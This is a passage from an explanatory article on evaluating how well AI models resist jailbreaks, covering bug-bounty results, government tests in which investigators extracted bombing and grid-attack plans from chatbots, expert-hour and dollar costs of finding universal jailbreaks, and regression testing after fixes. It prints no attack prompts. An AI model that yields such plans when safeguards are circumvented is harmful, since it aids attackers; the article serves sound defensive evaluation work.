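| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate for the second system is about half that for the first, but with so few weaknesses the difference could be chance. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the second would still look at least this much better about 25% of the time, even with independent queries.

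The third system shows more clearly how limited a clean result can be. In 569,000 queries, bounty programme participants found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. But Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version combines the two-stage design with a detector that reads the model's internal activations, and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak.

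In the GAO's tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, persistent investigators also obtained plans for bombings from two of the platforms and plans for attacks on the electrical grid from the other two. According to the GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. The time could differ for other topics and users.

According to Raw Story, the companies disputed parts of the report. They said the GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have found the same material. Without one, the tests can't show how much the plans would help an attacker, but the safeguards still failed to stop requests that had initially triggered them. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the investigators used a paid US account, which has a lower risk profile and different moderation rules. The result may not apply to other accounts,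 but an attacker could also buy a paid one. The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests in May, which only new tests can confirm.

### Measuring effort instead

Testers who cannot bound how often a deliberate attacker will succeed can instead measure how much work success takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this by timing expert red-teamers. It reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later.

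The 40-fold difference arose partly because the expert broke the first model with a technique that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second. A figure for one kind of request also doesn't apply to others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimate that finding one universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they give a lower bound of about $14,000, which they say is "not a certificate of safety". All these figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and picks combinations at random. On Grok 4.5, random search tried about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak it found, while an expert needed 1.3.

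A test with no successes can give a lower bound on the effort an attack takes, just as a sample with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, 1,700 hours without one means, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 570 hours on average. One success in 3,700 hours, as in Anthropic's public test, is compatible with an average of about 660 to 146,000 hours.

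The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because an expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner, and people learn as they go. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak in the earlier filters, but that average leaves out the time of everyone who failed. It may be a reasonable guide to what a skilled attacker needs, but someone who hires a crowd of unknown ability should expect to pay for many more hours.

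A bound on effort applies to finding an attack, not to using one. Once someone publishes a working prompt, other people can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The effort needed to find a new one can also drop suddenly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so earlier figures for the expert hours an attacker needs may now be too high. An attacker who finds one model too hard to break may also choose a weaker one.

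When the concern is deliberate misuse, the effort needed to break a defence is often a more useful measure than its failure rate. A defence that takes an expert several hours to break will stop many people who would have broken a weaker one in 10 minutes. It also gives the developer more time to notice the attempts.

### What automated tests do well

Automated tests are still useful, because one confirmed failure proves that a model can fail. A program can also send every model the same hundreds of thousands of prompts, more than any group of experts could write by hand, so comparisons between models don't depend on which red-teamer worked on which model.

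A random test can also show where a model is weak, even when the test greatly underestimates how often an expert would succeed. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of their random and expert-chosen attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five fields. The ten combinations of model and field ranked in nearly the same order under both kinds of attack, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could have used the random test to decide which safeguards to improve first.

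### Testing again after a fix

Automated tests are especially useful after a developer changes a model. Sending the old prompts again is a regression test, which checks that the fix works on known failures and that later updates don't undo it. But passing doesn't show that the model has become safer in general, because the developer used those failures to design the fix.

Suppose a test of 10,000 prompts produces 20 failures, and the developer blocks those 20 prompts exactly as written. Running the same test again produces no failures, which appears to put an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but the rate on new prompts from the same generator is still about 0.2%. A fresh sample of 1,500 prompts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

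Developers block particular prompts. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to be less effective, because companies patch attacks that circulate widely. They therefore kept the underlying techniques but wrote new prompts.

Testing a fix on new prompts from the old generator shows whether it extends to similar attacks, but an attacker may respond to the fix by trying something else. A new search for attacks is therefore also needed, as the retraining experiment with Rainbow Teaming showed.

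The new test should also cover areas that the developer did not mean to change. The expert-chosen attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attack.

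If the developer uses the new failures to improve the model again, those prompts become part of the regression test, and the next estimate of the failure rate needs another fresh sample.
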